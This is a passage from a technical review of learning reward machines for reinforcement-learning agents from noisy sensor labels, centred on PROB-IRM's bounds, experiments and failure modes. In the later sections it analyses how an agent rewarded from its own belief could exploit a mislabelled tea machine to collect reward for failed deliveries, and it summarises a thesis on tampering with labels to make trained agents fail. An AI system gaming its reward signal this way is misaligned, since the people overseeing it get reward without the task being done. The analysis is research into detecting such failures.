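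The learner needs enough traces to see this gap. Suppose that it chooses among N machines and may fail with probability at most δ, where failure means choosing a machine that is wrong on at least a share ε of traces. It doesn't know η but has an upper bound η_b below one half. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, states the required number of traces as

m ≥ 2 · ln(2N/δ) / (ε² · (1 − 2η_b)²).

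To check the bound, let s = ε(1 − 2η_b), the smallest possible gap between the true machine and a bad one. The learner can fail only if the true machine's observed rate rises to η + s/2 or some bad machine's rate falls to that level. By Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of independent draws strays from its expected value, each of these events has probability at most e^(−ms²/2), which equals δ/(2N) with m as above. There is one true machine and at most N − 1 bad ones, so the total probability of failure is at most δ/2, which is within the limit of δ.

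For the 280 trillion four-state machines over eight labels, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound gives these numbers.

| Upper bound on outcome noise | Traces sufficient |
|---|---|
| 0% | 7,392 |
| 10% | 11,550 |
| 20% | 20,534 |
| 30% | 46,200 |
| 40% | 184,800 |
| 45% | 739,200 |

The number of machines matters much less than the noise, because the formula uses only the logarithm of the number of machines. PROB-IRM's 1,224 candidate rules allow at most 2^1224 programs, for which the bound is about 266,000 traces at 10% noise.

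The figures in the table are higher than necessary. With no noise, Angluin and Laird need only (1/ε) · ln(N/δ) examples, which is 363 here, while the table gives 7,392. *Randomized Hypotheses and Minimum Disagreement Hypothesis for Learning with Noise* gives a sharper result, in which the number of examples grows with 1/ε rather than 1/ε², though its dependence on the noise rate is still 1/(1 − 2η)².

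The theory gives a sufficient number of traces, but it doesn't make the best machine easy to find. Angluin and Laird prove that minimising disagreements is NP-complete even for rules that only join propositions with "and". They leave open whether an algorithm for learning regular sets, which are the sets of sequences that finite automata recognise, could be adapted to random errors in its data.

### Estimating the rate from the traces

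The bound requires η_b, but Angluin and Laird show that a learner can find it from noisy data. The lowest disagreement rate among the machines estimates η, because the true machine's expected rate is η and no other machine's is lower. Their procedure starts by guessing η_b = 1/4. It draws enough traces to measure every machine's rate to within 1/8, and it stops if the lowest rate is below 1/8. Otherwise it repeats with guesses of 3/8, 7/16 and so on, halving the distance to 1/2 and measuring more precisely each time.

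For the four-state machines above, the first round needs about 1,230 traces and the second about 5,000. If the true rate is 10%, the procedure almost always stops in one of these rounds with η_b at 25% or 37.5%. Both are valid upper bounds, but they increase the number of traces required, which at 25% is 29,568 instead of 11,550.

With too few traces, the lowest rate underestimates the noise, because the best machine fits some of the errors. In the earlier example of ten Coffee traces with one flipped outcome, the best three-state machine gives the correct estimate of 10%, but the best four-state machine fits all ten traces, so the estimate drops to zero.

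One way to estimate the noise rate η without searching over machines is to compare repeated traces. If the events are correct and each outcome flips independently with probability η, two identical traces have different recorded outcomes with probability 2η(1 − η). For example, if 18% of identical pairs disagree, η is 10%. This method suits compressed traces because they often repeat.

The other adapts a step from Angluin and Laird's algorithm for logical formulas. If the task requires coffee, every trace without coffee that has a goal outcome is an error. If 400 traces lack coffee and 20 of them have goal outcomes, the outcome noise is 5%. A learner that doesn't know which events are necessary can compute this share for each proposition and take the smallest, provided at least one event is necessary and the agent often fails to reach it.

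None of the learners in the table uses either estimate, and both depend on correct events.

### Where traces break the assumptions

Angluin and Laird say their model fits settings where a reliable mechanism selects the examples and a separate, noisy one classifies them. They say it doesn't fit a noisy transmission line, because errors there can turn one example into another. Errors in an event detector can likewise turn one trace into another.

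Suppose an agent makes 1,000 deliveries, the coffee sensor misses 10% of them, and the agent visits the office without coffee 20 times. The record then has 120 copies of the trace ⟨{office}⟩, of which 100 are goals. The true machine disagrees with those 100, while a machine that rewards any visit to the office disagrees with only 20, so choosing the machine with the fewest disagreements gives the wrong one. Fewer than 10% of all traces conflict with the true machine, but 83% of the copies of this trace do. The estimate based on traces without coffee would also give 83%, which differs from both the sensor's error rate and the share of wrong outcomes.

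Angluin and Laird give a similar example with two kinds of case and an average noise rate of 49.2%. One kind makes up a tenth of the data, but its labels are wrong 60% of the time, so a wrong rule can disagree with the recorded labels less often than the right one does.

Unequal noise rates are not a problem as long as each stays below one half. *Noise in Classification* (2020) calls this case bounded noise and finds that the learner needs fewer samples than it would if the errors could follow any pattern. *Binary Classification with Classical Instances and Quantum Labels* (2020) extends the classical result to two classes with different flip rates, as long as one upper bound covers both. A learner could therefore cope with a supervisor who misses successes more often than they report false ones.

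PROB-IRM's class weights lower the limit of one half. If a goal trace weighs 16 and an incomplete trace 4, as in an earlier example, a learner does better to accept a trace when more than 20% of its copies are goals. If the first batch has one delivery and 300 timeouts, a goal copy weighs 300 times as much as an incomplete one, and the limit falls to about 1 in 300.

Systematic errors can be harder to learn from than random ones. Kearns and Li analyse an adversary who can replace a share η of the examples with anything. The learner can reach an error of ε only if η is below ε/(1 + ε). For ε = 0.1 that limit is about 9%, compared with almost 50% for random label flips. A camera that always mistakes one square for the office isn't malicious, but its errors are systematic, so the guarantee for random flips doesn't cover it.

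The traces must also come from a fixed distribution. This condition fails when an agent learns while collecting them, because its routes keep changing. It also fails in JIRP, which stores only the traces that contradict its current machine.

### What happens when κ is too low or too high

Gaglione and colleagues knew that an error tolerance of κ = 0.05 would allow the formula behind their noisy data, because they had flipped the labels on 5% of the traces themselves. A user with real traces doesn't know what fraction of them is mislabelled.

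Setting κ equal to the noise rate is too strict, because the number of errors varies from one set of traces to the next. At 5% outcome noise, 100 traces contain more than five errors 38% of the time. In those cases κ = 0.05 excludes the true machine, and the learner goes on to search larger ones. The search then takes longer and returns a machine that fits some of the errors, or no machine if too many traces contradict each other.

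A margin fixes this but can let simpler machines pass. By the formula for the disagreement rate, a machine that is wrong on a share d of traces typically passes if d is at most (κ − η)/(1 − 2η). This table shows how large a margin is needed at 5% noise.

| Traces | κ that admits the true machine about 99% of the time | Share of traces a simpler machine can get wrong and still typically pass |
|---|---|---|
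| 100 | 0.10 | 5.6% |
| 1,000 | 0.066 | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.055 | 0.6% |

With 100 traces, the learner can therefore miss a branch of the task that matters in one episode out of twenty. Adding traces helps only if the user also lowers κ.

### Choosing κ with held-out traces

A user who doesn't know the noise rate can set some traces aside, have the learner find the best machine of each size on the rest, and count how many held-out traces each machine misclassifies. The held-out outcomes are noisy too, but random flips don't change how the machines rank, so the one with the fewest held-out errors is probably the closest to the truth.

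In the earlier example, the best machines with three, four, five and six states misclassified 20, 18, 4 and 3 of the 100 traces used for learning. Suppose they misclassify 21, 20, 5 and 8 of another 100 held-out traces. The sixth state helped only on the traces used for learning, so it probably fits errors, and the user would keep the five-state machine. Its held-out error of 5% also estimates the noise rate, and the user could set κ a little above it the next time the learner runs.

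This takes far fewer traces than the bound above, because the held-out set has to separate only a few finished machines instead of trillions of possible ones. If the true machine and a rival differ on 5% of traces, they differ on about five of 100 held-out traces, and the rival scores better only if at least three of those five outcomes are wrong. The probability of that is 0.9% at 10% noise and 16% at 30% noise.

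Three precautions matter for reward machines:

- Copies sampled from one noisy trace have to stay together. PROB-IRM draws ten grounded traces from each episode, and if some went into each set, the held-out set would reward a machine for fitting that episode's errors.
- The held-out traces should include varied behaviour. If a trained agent always follows one route, a machine that only recognises that route will have no held-out errors.
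- Held-out traces can't reveal a fault that they share with the others. If the sensor misses coffee in both sets, the machine that gives reward for the office alone wins in both.

The same procedure can set a penalty, but Parac and colleagues instead tuned PROB-IRM's settings by random search on the Coffee task and kept them for every other task and noise level.

### The penalty budget and its one experiment

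PROB-IRM has no κ, but its penalty budget has a similar role, because raising it increases the penalty for each unexplained trace relative to the penalty for an extra edge in the machine. Parac and colleagues tested different budgets on the CoffeeMail task.

Budgets of 100 and 200 put too much weight on compactness, and ILASP returned machines that didn't solve the task reliably. Higher budgets did better, but their results varied more between runs. The default is 3,200, which Parac and colleagues describe as the smallest budget at which ILASP consistently finds a solution within its 60-minute limit.

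"Smallest" is probably a mistake for "largest". ILASP finds the best program by raising a limit on the score until some program meets it, so larger penalties should make the search longer, and the runs with budgets of 100 and 200 produced machines. Either way, the budget depended on computing time, not on the noise rate. It stayed at 3,200 whether the sensors were perfect, in which case exact consistency would have been appropriate, or one coffee report in five was false.

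### How rare a behaviour can be and still earn an edge

Parac and colleagues' settings imply how common a behaviour must be for ILASP to learn it, though they don't calculate this themselves. An edge counts 2 and each condition 1, so an edge with three conditions adds 5 to the program's length. If the machine needs only one such edge to explain a behaviour, ILASP adds it only if the traces that show the behaviour have a total penalty above 5. If all three outcomes are present, each receives a third of the budget, so with a budget of 3,200 each outcome has a total penalty of about 1,067. The behaviour must therefore make up more than 5/1,067, or about 0.5%, of the traces with that outcome.

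The last column applies the same arithmetic to the second order of collection in CoffeeMail, which adds 7 to the length.

| Budget | Total penalty per outcome | Share needed for one edge with three conditions | Share needed for CoffeeMail's second order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33 | 15% | 21% |
| 200 | 67 | 7.5% | 10.5% |
| 3,200 | 1,067 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 3,333 | 0.15% | 0.2% |

At a budget of 100, if an agent fetched the mail first in one delivery out of six, its machine would leave out that route. This may be why the low budgets failed, although the published results don't show which parts of the task the machines left out.

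The same cutoff applies to detection errors. At a budget of 3,200, the learner adds an edge for a faulty pattern once it exceeds 0.5% of its outcome, unless other traces contradict it. If fewer than 213 episodes have that outcome, a single episode whose ten grounded copies all contain the error is enough. A lower budget would protect against this but would also remove more real behaviour, because the budget filters patterns only by how often they occur.

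PROB-IRM also discards any example with a penalty below 2, which acts as a second cutoff. At a budget of 3,200, this removes any distinct trace that makes up less than 0.19% of its outcome. A common behaviour can disappear if every instance looks slightly different. For example, 100 deliveries give 1,000 grounded traces. If no two were alike, each would have a penalty of 1.07, and PROB-IRM would discard them all. Compression makes this unlikely for short tasks, but long traces with many incidental events are less likely to repeat. In the CoffeeMail experiment, Parac and colleagues scaled the minimum in proportion to the budget so that higher budgets wouldn't include more examples. At the lowest budgets, rounding still reduces small penalties to zero. With a budget of 100, this affects any distinct trace that makes up less than 1.5% of its outcome.

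### What noise rate does 3,200 imply?

We can roughly convert the log-odds penalty, which is 3.2 bits per wrong trace at 10% noise, into PROB-IRM's units of length. In the simple code used earlier, a transition with one condition took 7.6 bits. PROB-IRM gives it a length of 3, so one unit of length is worth about 2.5 bits, and the penalty per trace at 10% noise should be about 1.25. If we ignore the class weights, a budget of 3,200 provides that penalty when there are about 2,560 episodes.

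| Episodes in the record | Outcome noise implied by a budget of 3,200 |
|---|---|
| 256 | less than 1 in a billion |
| 2,560 | 10% |
| 25,600 | 45% |

Because the budget is fixed, PROB-IRM treats almost every trace as reliable early in training but treats each one as very unreliable by the end. Assuming a constant noise rate would require raising the budget in proportion to the number of episodes, which would slow ILASP's search as training went on.

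## How much noise do these learners withstand in experiments?

The main evidence comes from the two PROB-IRM papers. In the 2026 tests, PROB-IRM learned five of six tasks about as well as an agent that started with the correct machine, even when one report in five from a noisy sensor was false. PROB-IRM's performance fell at that noise level on the sixth task, VisitABCD, where the agent must visit four places in order.

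### Six tasks and three noise levels

Parac and colleagues ran three tasks in OfficeWorld, where the agent sees only its own position, and three in WaterWorld, where it sees the balls' positions and how fast they move but learns a ball's colour only by touching it.

| Task | What the agent must do | Step limit |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | fetch coffee, then go to the office | 500 |
| CoffeeMail | fetch coffee and mail in either order, then go to the office | 500 |
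| VisitABCD | visit A, B, C and D in order | 1,000 |
| RGB | touch a red, a green and a blue ball in order | 150 |
| RG-B | touch red before green, and blue at any point | 150 |
| RGBC | touch red, green, blue and cyan in order | 150 |

Each OfficeWorld experiment covered five sets of ten random maps, with the agent and objects in random places. Each WaterWorld experiment covered five random starting arrangements of the balls.

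The main experiments added noise only to the sensor for the first event the task requires. CoffeeMail has no fixed first event, so both its coffee and mail sensors were noisy. Sensor confidence was 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8.

Many episodes still contain errors. Suppose a map has two coffee squares and one A square, and an untrained agent wanders until the step limit without reaching any of them. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, an episode of the Coffee task has a 90% chance of at least one false coffee report. An episode of VisitABCD has the same chance of at least one false A report, because it is twice as long but A is half as common. At a confidence of 0.9, both chances are 65%.

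The experiments compared PROB-IRM with three other agents. All four trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that improves a neural network's choices in small steps.

- One agent had a correct, handcrafted machine and tracked its state with the same kind of belief as PROB-IRM.
- ISA learned a machine from the raw sensor reports and had to fit every trace. Its policy received a single machine state in place of a belief.
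- A recurrent policy had no machine. It received the noisy labels and had to remember what mattered in a network memory of 32 units.

Parac and colleagues measure success by total reward per episode, excluding shaping rewards. They don't specify whether this is the environment's own reward or the reward that PROB-IRM calculates from its belief. The difference matters because a wrong reward machine that accepts too easily would raise the calculated reward even if the agent hadn't completed the task.

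### Results by task

The 2026 paper gives most results as learning curves, so the comparison has to be in words.

| Task | PROB-IRM | ISA | Recurrent policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | matches the handcrafted machine at every noise level, but learns more slowly | good without noise, much worse with it | never succeeds consistently |
| CoffeeMail | comparable to the handcrafted machine at every noise level | good without noise, worse than on Coffee with it | fails |
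| VisitABCD | succeeds at 1.0 and 0.9, falls behind at 0.8 | good without noise, doesn't converge with it | fails |
| RGB | close to the handcrafted machine at every noise level | good without noise, much worse with it | learns much more slowly |
| RG-B | matches the handcrafted machine in reward and speed | much worse with noise | learns more slowly, but succeeds |
| RGBC | succeeds at every noise level | fails even without noise | makes no progress |

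PROB-IRM's main disadvantage on the easier tasks is time, since it has to find a good machine before its policy can improve much. On Coffee, it needed only one ILASP run to find a good machine at each noise level. In a separate Coffee test with all three relevant sensors noisy, PROB-IRM outperformed the handcrafted machine.

Parac and colleagues attribute the drop on VisitABCD to one particularly difficult seed (random configuration). The amount of noise doesn't explain the drop, because PROB-IRM coped with Coffee, where a wandering agent is as likely to get a false first event as in VisitABCD, and with CoffeeMail, where, with one mail square on the map, the chance of a false coffee or mail report rises to 97%. The length of the sequence is a more likely cause, because an untrained agent seldom visits four places in the right order, so it produces few successful traces to learn from.

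Five configurations are too few to show how often such failures happen. If each configuration counts as one success or failure, four successes out of five give a 95% confidence interval of 28% to 99% for the true success rate. Even five out of five would give a lower bound of only about 48%. The result at 0.8 could come from one unlucky set of maps or from a method that fails on a large minority of them.

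### What the baselines measure

ISA differs from PROB-IRM both in how it learns a machine and in how it tracks the machine's state. Even if ISA has learned the correct machine, a false coffee report moves its agent into the "has coffee" state, and the agent then goes to the office without coffee. ISA's drop in performance under noise therefore reflects both learning and tracking errors. PROB-IRM's success on Coffee with hard labels suggests that learning accounts for more of the gap between the two methods, but that test covered only one task.

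ISA's failure on RGBC has a different cause. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues had reported good results for ISA on this task, and Parac and colleagues attribute the difference to their own training setup. The new setup collects many episodes in parallel, checks them all at the end of a training round, and adds every conflicting trace at once, rather than relearning at the first counterexample. The resulting learning problem was so large that ISA timed out.

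If the published batch size of 32,768 steps is the experience collected per round, each round contains at least 218 WaterWorld episodes. ISA might have avoided the timeout by taking one counterexample from each batch, solving the small problem, and checking the remaining traces against the new machine. The RGBC result is therefore not evidence about noise. The same setup may also have hurt ISA on the noisy versions of the other tasks, because false counterexamples also arrived in batches.

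The recurrent policy failed on all three OfficeWorld tasks even with perfect sensors, so its failures there don't measure noise tolerance either. It had to find a reward that came only at the end of an episode of up to 1,000 steps, while the agents with machines received shaping rewards along the way. Its memory of 32 units was the largest tried in the hyperparameter search (8, 16 and 32), so a larger one might have done better.

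The 2026 paper calls the agent of Verginis and colleagues the work most similar to PROB-IRM but doesn't use it as a baseline. That agent is hard to use in WaterWorld, but it has worked in OfficeWorld, and a direct comparison there would have shown whether it is better to correct the labels or to tolerate their errors.

### Longer sequences

Parac and colleagues also varied the number of places in VisitABCD, with sensor confidence at 0.8. Agents did well on sequences of up to three places. Performance began to decline at four and dropped drastically at five.

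They attribute this to a shortage of error-free goal traces. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, with one report per required event, the share of grounded goal traces that contain all n required events is 0.8ⁿ.

| Places to visit | Grounded goal traces with every required event | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 51% | high |
| 4 | 41% | begins to fall |
| 5 | 33% | drops drastically |

This explanation holds only if every place's sensor is noisy. If only the first sensor were noisy, the share would stay near 80% for any sequence length. The four-place version of this test is therefore probably harder than the main VisitABCD experiment, in which only the sensor for A was noisy.

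The fall from 51% to 33% is also too gradual to explain the collapse on its own. Longer sequences are harder to complete by chance, so the agent has fewer goal traces of any kind. Noise also affects an agent that already has the correct machine. After five single reports at 0.8, the agent is only 33% confident that it has finished. This gives a prediction error of 1.12, well above the 0.6 that triggers relearning. Some of the collapse may therefore come from acting on noisy labels rather than from learning the machine.

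### Trained classifiers as detectors

The sensors in the main experiments almost never miss an event. Only the experiment with linear classifiers has detectors that often miss events as well. It used the Coffee task, and the quality of the classifiers varied widely over ten runs.

| Event | Lowest F1 | Average F1 | Highest F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| coffee | 0.87 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| mail | 0.80 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
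| office | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.90 |
| decoration | 0.40 | 0.59 | 0.80 |
| A | 0.60 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| D | 0.70 | 0.92 | 1.00 |

The two weakest classifiers, for the office and decorations, both matter in the Coffee task. The decorations classifier has an F1 score of 0.59, so if its precision and recall are equal, 41% of its decoration reports are wrong and it misses 41% of the decorations.

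PROB-IRM did only slightly worse than the agent with the handcrafted machine, so most of the loss came from the detectors and how the agent used their scores, not from errors in the learned machine. This is encouraging for PROB-IRM, but Coffee is the easiest of the six tasks. If longer tasks magnify errors as they did with the simulated sensors, detectors of this quality would probably cause much larger losses on VisitABCD.

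### Running time

Noise can also make learning slower. Parac and colleagues measured the share of each run's total time that ILASP took.

| Task | Average at 1.0 | Average at 0.9 | Average at 0.8 | Highest at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% | <0.01% |
| CoffeeMail | 0.02% | 0.21% | 0.31% | 0.96% |
| VisitABCD | 0.18% | 1.75% | 27.14% | 75.42% |
| RGB | 0.05% | 0.23% | 2.40% | 7.10% |
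| RG-B | 1.38% | 0.53% | 0.56% | 2.23% |
| RGBC | 3.90% | 2.99% | 5.83% | 30.66% |

On Coffee and CoffeeMail, ILASP's share of the running time never reached 1%. On VisitABCD, its average share at the 0.8 setting was about 150 times its share without noise. In the worst run, ILASP took three quarters of the time.

They attribute the growth to the increasing number of examples during training and to ILASP having to raise its limit on the score more often before it finds a program that meets it. Noise probably also contributes by making the examples more varied. Ten draws from an episode with perfect sensors all produce the same trace, whereas ten draws from an episode with three separate doubtful reports, each at 0.8, produce about four different ones.

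The claim that computation time rises with noise fits VisitABCD and RGB well, but not all of WaterWorld. ILASP's share of the running time fell on RG-B as noise increased, and on RGBC it was lower at 0.9 than at 1.0. The shares are small and the runs differ widely, so the order may be due to chance. The shares depend on how long the policy trains, so they don't show how many hours ILASP would need for a larger task.

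### What changed between 2024 and 2026

Parać and colleagues tested the first version of PROB-IRM, which used tabular Q-learning instead of a neural network, on three sets of 10 or 50 OfficeWorld maps. They tried sensor confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5.

With all sensors noisy at a confidence of 0.5, the experiment produced no result within 24 hours. At that confidence, half of all reports are false, and only a quarter of the grounded traces from a clean coffee delivery contain both the coffee and the office, compared with 64% at 0.8. The 2024 paper gives about 0.75 as a soft lower limit on usable sensor confidence. Above that, the method worked but often relearned its machine, particularly with more noise, and it was weaker on CoffeeMail and VisitABCD.

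By 2026, PROB-IRM matched the handcrafted machine on CoffeeMail at every level tested and solved VisitABCD at 0.9. It also no longer relearned more often as noise increased. Parac and colleagues had replaced the table with a neural network, collected more traces between checks and added examples generated from the current machine, so it is unclear how much each change contributed to the improvements.

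The 2026 version of PROB-IRM gets better results than the 2024 version at noise levels where the older one already worked to some extent, but the experiments don't show that it tolerates more noise. Their lowest confidence, 0.8, is above the 2024 version's soft limit of 0.75, and the main experiments don't make every sensor noisy. Neither paper reports success at a confidence of 0.5 with all sensors noisy.

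### How far the results extend

Both environments are small simulations. In the main experiments, the simulator generates sensor errors using the same sensitivity and specificity that the agent uses to calculate its probabilities, so the agent has its sensors' exact error rates. No experiment gives the agent a wrong estimate, such as a stated confidence of 0.9 for a sensor that is right only 70% of the times it fires. The trained classifiers come closest to this case, but their F1 scores don't show how well calibrated they are.

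Every test also assumes that outcomes are reported without error. A supervisor who sometimes reported a failed delivery as a success would affect both how a machine is learned and the decision to replace it, but neither paper tests this.

The same six researchers wrote both papers, and two of them, Furelos-Blanco and Russo, also co-wrote ISA. About a dozen searches found no independent replication of PROB-IRM, only related work on different questions. Dewidar and Umili found that their method had an advantage over recurrent networks, which supports PROB-IRM's result against its recurrent baseline. But their method learns its own event detector, so their experiments don't set a sensor error rate.

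*RM-VLM* uses noisy labels from a vision-language model and computes a belief from each detector's true and false positive rates. Its machines also include physical preconditions that the task description doesn't mention. If a drawer must be unlocked before it can open, a false report of an open drawer can't complete the task early. This protects an agent while it acts, but it isn't a test of whether a learner can recover a machine from faulty traces.

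Parac and colleagues have published their code, the learning curves of individual runs, the learned machines and ILASP's logs, so another group could check, without repeating the training, how many of the learned machines match the true tasks.

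## When does tolerance make the learner lose the true task?

A learned machine can earn high rewards and still describe the wrong task. Tolerance adds to this risk because a learner that is allowed to leave traces unexplained can also leave out real rules. Sometimes the machine differs from the true task for other reasons, such as a detector that repeats the same mistake or a map that never tests part of the task.

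### A real rule with four traces behind it

In a variant of the Coffee task without decorations, the agent can fail in two ways. The episode ends if it enters the office without coffee or spills the coffee by crossing square D. The sensors are perfect. The agent records 1,500 dead-ends, four of which are spills, and each spill compresses to ⟨{coffee}, {D}⟩.

When all three outcomes are present, PROB-IRM gives the dead-ends a total penalty of about 1,067. The spills account for 4/1,500 of that, or 2.8, which rounds to 3. To explain the spills, the machine needs an edge from u₁ to the rejecting state with the conditions "D" and "not office" (the second keeps the machine deterministic). That edge adds 4 to the machine's length, which is more than the penalty of 3, so ILASP gets a better score by leaving it out.

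Now suppose that D is harmless, and a supervisor filed four timeouts as dead-ends by mistake. The four traces look the same as they would if the rule were real, so their frequency among dead-ends can't distinguish the rule from the error. Counting how often the agent carried coffee across D without failing can help. If it did so 396 times, the four failures are probably errors. If it crossed only four times and failed each time, a rule is much more likely, because four independent errors have a probability of 1 in 100 million at 1% outcome noise.

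PROB-IRM's score would count the 396 harmless crossings against the rule, but it gives no extra credit to a rule that no trace contradicts. A penalty based on the noise rate would keep the rule here. In the simple code used earlier, the edge takes about 11 bits and each unexplained trace adds 7.6 bits at 1% outcome noise or 4.2 bits at 10%, so two spills are enough to justify the rule at 1% and three at 10%. PROB-IRM drops the rule after four spills because its fixed budget has by then reduced the penalty for one dead-end episode to 0.7.

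The timing of the first spill also matters. A single spill among the first 100 dead-ends would have had a penalty of about 11, enough to add the edge. The traces that PROB-IRM generates from its current machine would then have helped to keep the edge. One wrongly filed timeout at that point would also have added a false rule, unless harmless crossings outweighed it.

Dropping the rule changes what the agent learns, because PROB-IRM calculates rewards from the machine. The environment still ends the episode after a spill, so the agent loses the reward for the delivery, but the machine no longer subtracts 1. Suppose moves sometimes slip, and the short route past D ends in a spill one time in five. A safe detour takes 35 more steps, so its reward is worth 0.70 at PROB-IRM's discount factor of 0.99. With the true machine, the short route is worth about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the agent takes the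 detour. Without the rule, the short route is worth about 0.8, so the agent takes it instead.

### Errors that repeat

With enough data, a learner with a fixed penalty per trace would learn the spill rule, but extra data doesn't help when the detector makes the same mistake every time.

Suppose a map also has a tea machine, and the detector mislabels tea as coffee. The agent passes B on its way to the tea. In 1,000 episodes, it delivers coffee 600 times without passing B and 100 times after passing B, and takes tea to the office 300 times without reward. Each tea trip produces the trace ⟨{B}, {coffee}, {office}⟩ with the outcome "incomplete". A rival to the true machine that ignores any coffee fetched after B fits most of the 1,000 traces.

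| Traces misclassified | True machine | "Coffee after B doesn't count" |
|---|---|---|
| detector always reports tea as coffee, 1,000 episodes | 300 | 100 |
| the same, 10,000 episodes | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| detector reports tea as coffee one time in ten, 1,000 episodes | 30 | 100 |
| the same, 10,000 episodes | 300 | 1,000 |

More data favours the true machine when the error is occasional, because correct traces outnumber faulty ones. With the constant error, however, the rival machine scores better, and its lead grows as the number of traces increases from 200 to 2,000.

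Confidence scores don't solve this. If the detector gives the tea a score of 0.8 for coffee, PROB-IRM's sampling keeps the false coffee in 80% of the grounded traces. The rival still beats the true machine by 240 to 80 on the traces that separate them.

Sensitivity and specificity can't reveal the problem either. If the agent visits OfficeWorld's squares equally often, a coffee sensor that always fires on the coffee squares and the tea square, and nowhere else, has a specificity of 105/106, or 99.1%. A sensor whose false alarms occur at random on any square can have the same sensitivity and specificity. PROB-IRM would assign a probability of 0.67 that a coffee report from either sensor is correct, although the first is always right on the coffee squares and always wrong on the tea square.

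Training on several maps would break the accidental link between tea and B. But the tea trips would then give the same trace as real deliveries, and no machine could tell them apart unless the detector also had a proposition for tea.

Tests of agents that already have the correct machine show a similar contrast between one-off and repeated errors. Nodari and Cerutti (2023), in *Assessing the Robustness of Intelligence-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, trained ten agents in each of two environments with perfect labels, then altered labels at random in the test episodes. In CookieWorld, the button-and-cookie environment described earlier, success fell from 100% to 84% with 10% of labels altered, and to 45% with 50% altered. In SymbolWorld, where a symbol shown at the start of the episode indicates which object to collect, success was still 93% with half of the labels altered.

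However, every failure in SymbolWorld came from an agent that collected the wrong object. If the label that carries the instruction is wrong, the machine moves to a state for a different goal, and later correct labels don't move it back.

In the master's thesis *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nodari (2023) studied deliberate tampering that hides particular events from trained agents. When the tampering hid the first report of the button press in CookieWorld, agents pressed the button again and never failed. When it hid every report of the press, they always failed. In another environment, altering fewer than 0.3% of labels caused failure in 66% of episodes, though Nodari cautions that this figure comes from a single agent. Agents trained with reward shaping failed in less than 5% of episodes under the same kinds of brief tampering.

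### Do agents seek out false detections?

An agent that trains on faulty labels could learn to trigger them for reward. Nodari's two studies can't show this, because their agents finished training before the errors began. The thesis also concentrates on hiding real events and leaves most of the work on adding false ones for later. PROB-IRM agents train on noisy labels, but neither PROB-IRM paper reports a policy that exploits them. The nearest evidence is the repeated digging that Li and colleagues saw in their gold environment, but those agents received true rewards, so they gained nothing by it.

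PROB-IRM's agents have a stronger incentive, because their rewards come from their belief. Suppose the tea machine is closer than the coffee machine, and the tea report and the office report each have a probability of 0.8. Taking tea to the office raises the belief in the accepting state to 0.64. PROB-IRM then ends the episode, and the agent has earned 0.64 for a failed delivery. It would have earned the same for delivering coffee with the same sensor readings, so the shorter trip is the better policy.

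Relearning would probably not correct this. The episode's error is −ln 0.36 = 1.02, above the threshold of 0.6, so PROB-IRM would call ILASP. But the class weights give the goal examples the same total penalty as the incomplete examples. A machine that stops rewarding "coffee, then office" misclassifies the goal traces that contain both events, while one that keeps rewarding it misclassifies the matching tea traces, which are only part of the incomplete class. The machine that keeps the reward therefore usually scores better, even if tea trips greatly outnumber real deliveries.

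### The learned machine that beat the correct one

In the Coffee test with all three relevant sensors noisy, agents that learned their reward machine did better than agents given the handcrafted one. According to Parac and colleagues, when the coffee and office sensors are both noisy, a little belief passes along the handcrafted machine's direct edge from u₀ to the accepting state at every step. This belief accumulates and can end the episode too early. They say the learned machine slows the accumulation.

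The direct edge alone seems too small a cause. At a sensor confidence of 0.8, on a map with two coffee squares and one office, the coffee sensor gives a false report on 1 in 213 readings and the office sensor on 1 in 429. An agent that wanders for 500 steps without reaching either place has about a 0.5% chance that both sensors fire falsely on the same step, but about a 47% chance of a false coffee report followed later by a false office report. That sequence puts 0.64 of the belief in the accepting state and ends the episode. Any machine that accepts coffee and then the office, including the true one, has this weakness.

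The noisy decoration sensor could matter more. If the map has just one decoration, a wandering agent has a 69% chance of a false decoration report in 500 steps. One such report moves 0.8 of the belief to the rejecting state, which ends the episode with a reward of about −0.8. A learned machine without the decoration rule would prevent these early endings. Its agent would still have a reason to avoid real decorations, because they end the episode before the delivery.

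Reward shaping may also have helped, since it gives a bonus for fetching coffee only if the machine lacks the direct edge.

A machine that lacks only the direct edge is still right about every trace that OfficeWorld can produce, but a machine without the decoration rule describes a different task. Either could earn more than the handcrafted machine, so the higher return doesn't show that the learner recovered the task. Inspecting the machines that Parać and colleagues published would show which kind they are. The group had described the learned machines as "potentially imperfect" in 2024, but that year's version of the test with all sensors noisy had no handcrafted machine for comparison.

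### Losing a step without any noise

In some tasks, a learner can miss a step even when every label is right. Parac and colleagues describe a Coffee task in which the agent can reach the office only after it has been to the coffee machine, so a machine with a single edge, "office", classifies all traces correctly. They call this overgeneralisation, because the machine also accepts a visit to the office without coffee, which the environment can't produce.

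In PROB-IRM, the one-edge machine has length 3 and the machine for "coffee, then office" has length 6. Both fit every trace, so the learner picks the shorter one whatever the penalty for missing a trace, even an infinite one. Parac and colleagues note that ISA and JIRP have the same problem because they also look for a minimal machine.

Parac and colleagues also point out that noise can help by breaking the fixed order of events. A false office report in an episode without coffee gives the trace ⟨{office}⟩ with outcome incomplete, which the one-edge machine misclassifies. At a sensor confidence of 0.8 for the office, about 21% of 100-step episodes without coffee contain such a report. ILASP adds the coffee step once these traces have a total penalty above 3, or less than 0.3% of the incomplete class. The main PROB-IRM experiments wouldn't benefit, because on this task they add noise only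 to the coffee sensor.

The missing step does no harm on the original map, where the agent can only enter the office by passing the coffee machine. On a map with another way in, the same reward machine would reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

### Three ways to measure fidelity

Agreement on clean traces is the share of correctly labelled traces on which the learned machine gives the right outcome. A simulator can supply these traces because it has access to the true events. The result depends on the policy used to collect them. If a rule matters in one episode out of 1,000, the test must include about 3,000 episodes to have a 95% chance of covering it at least once.

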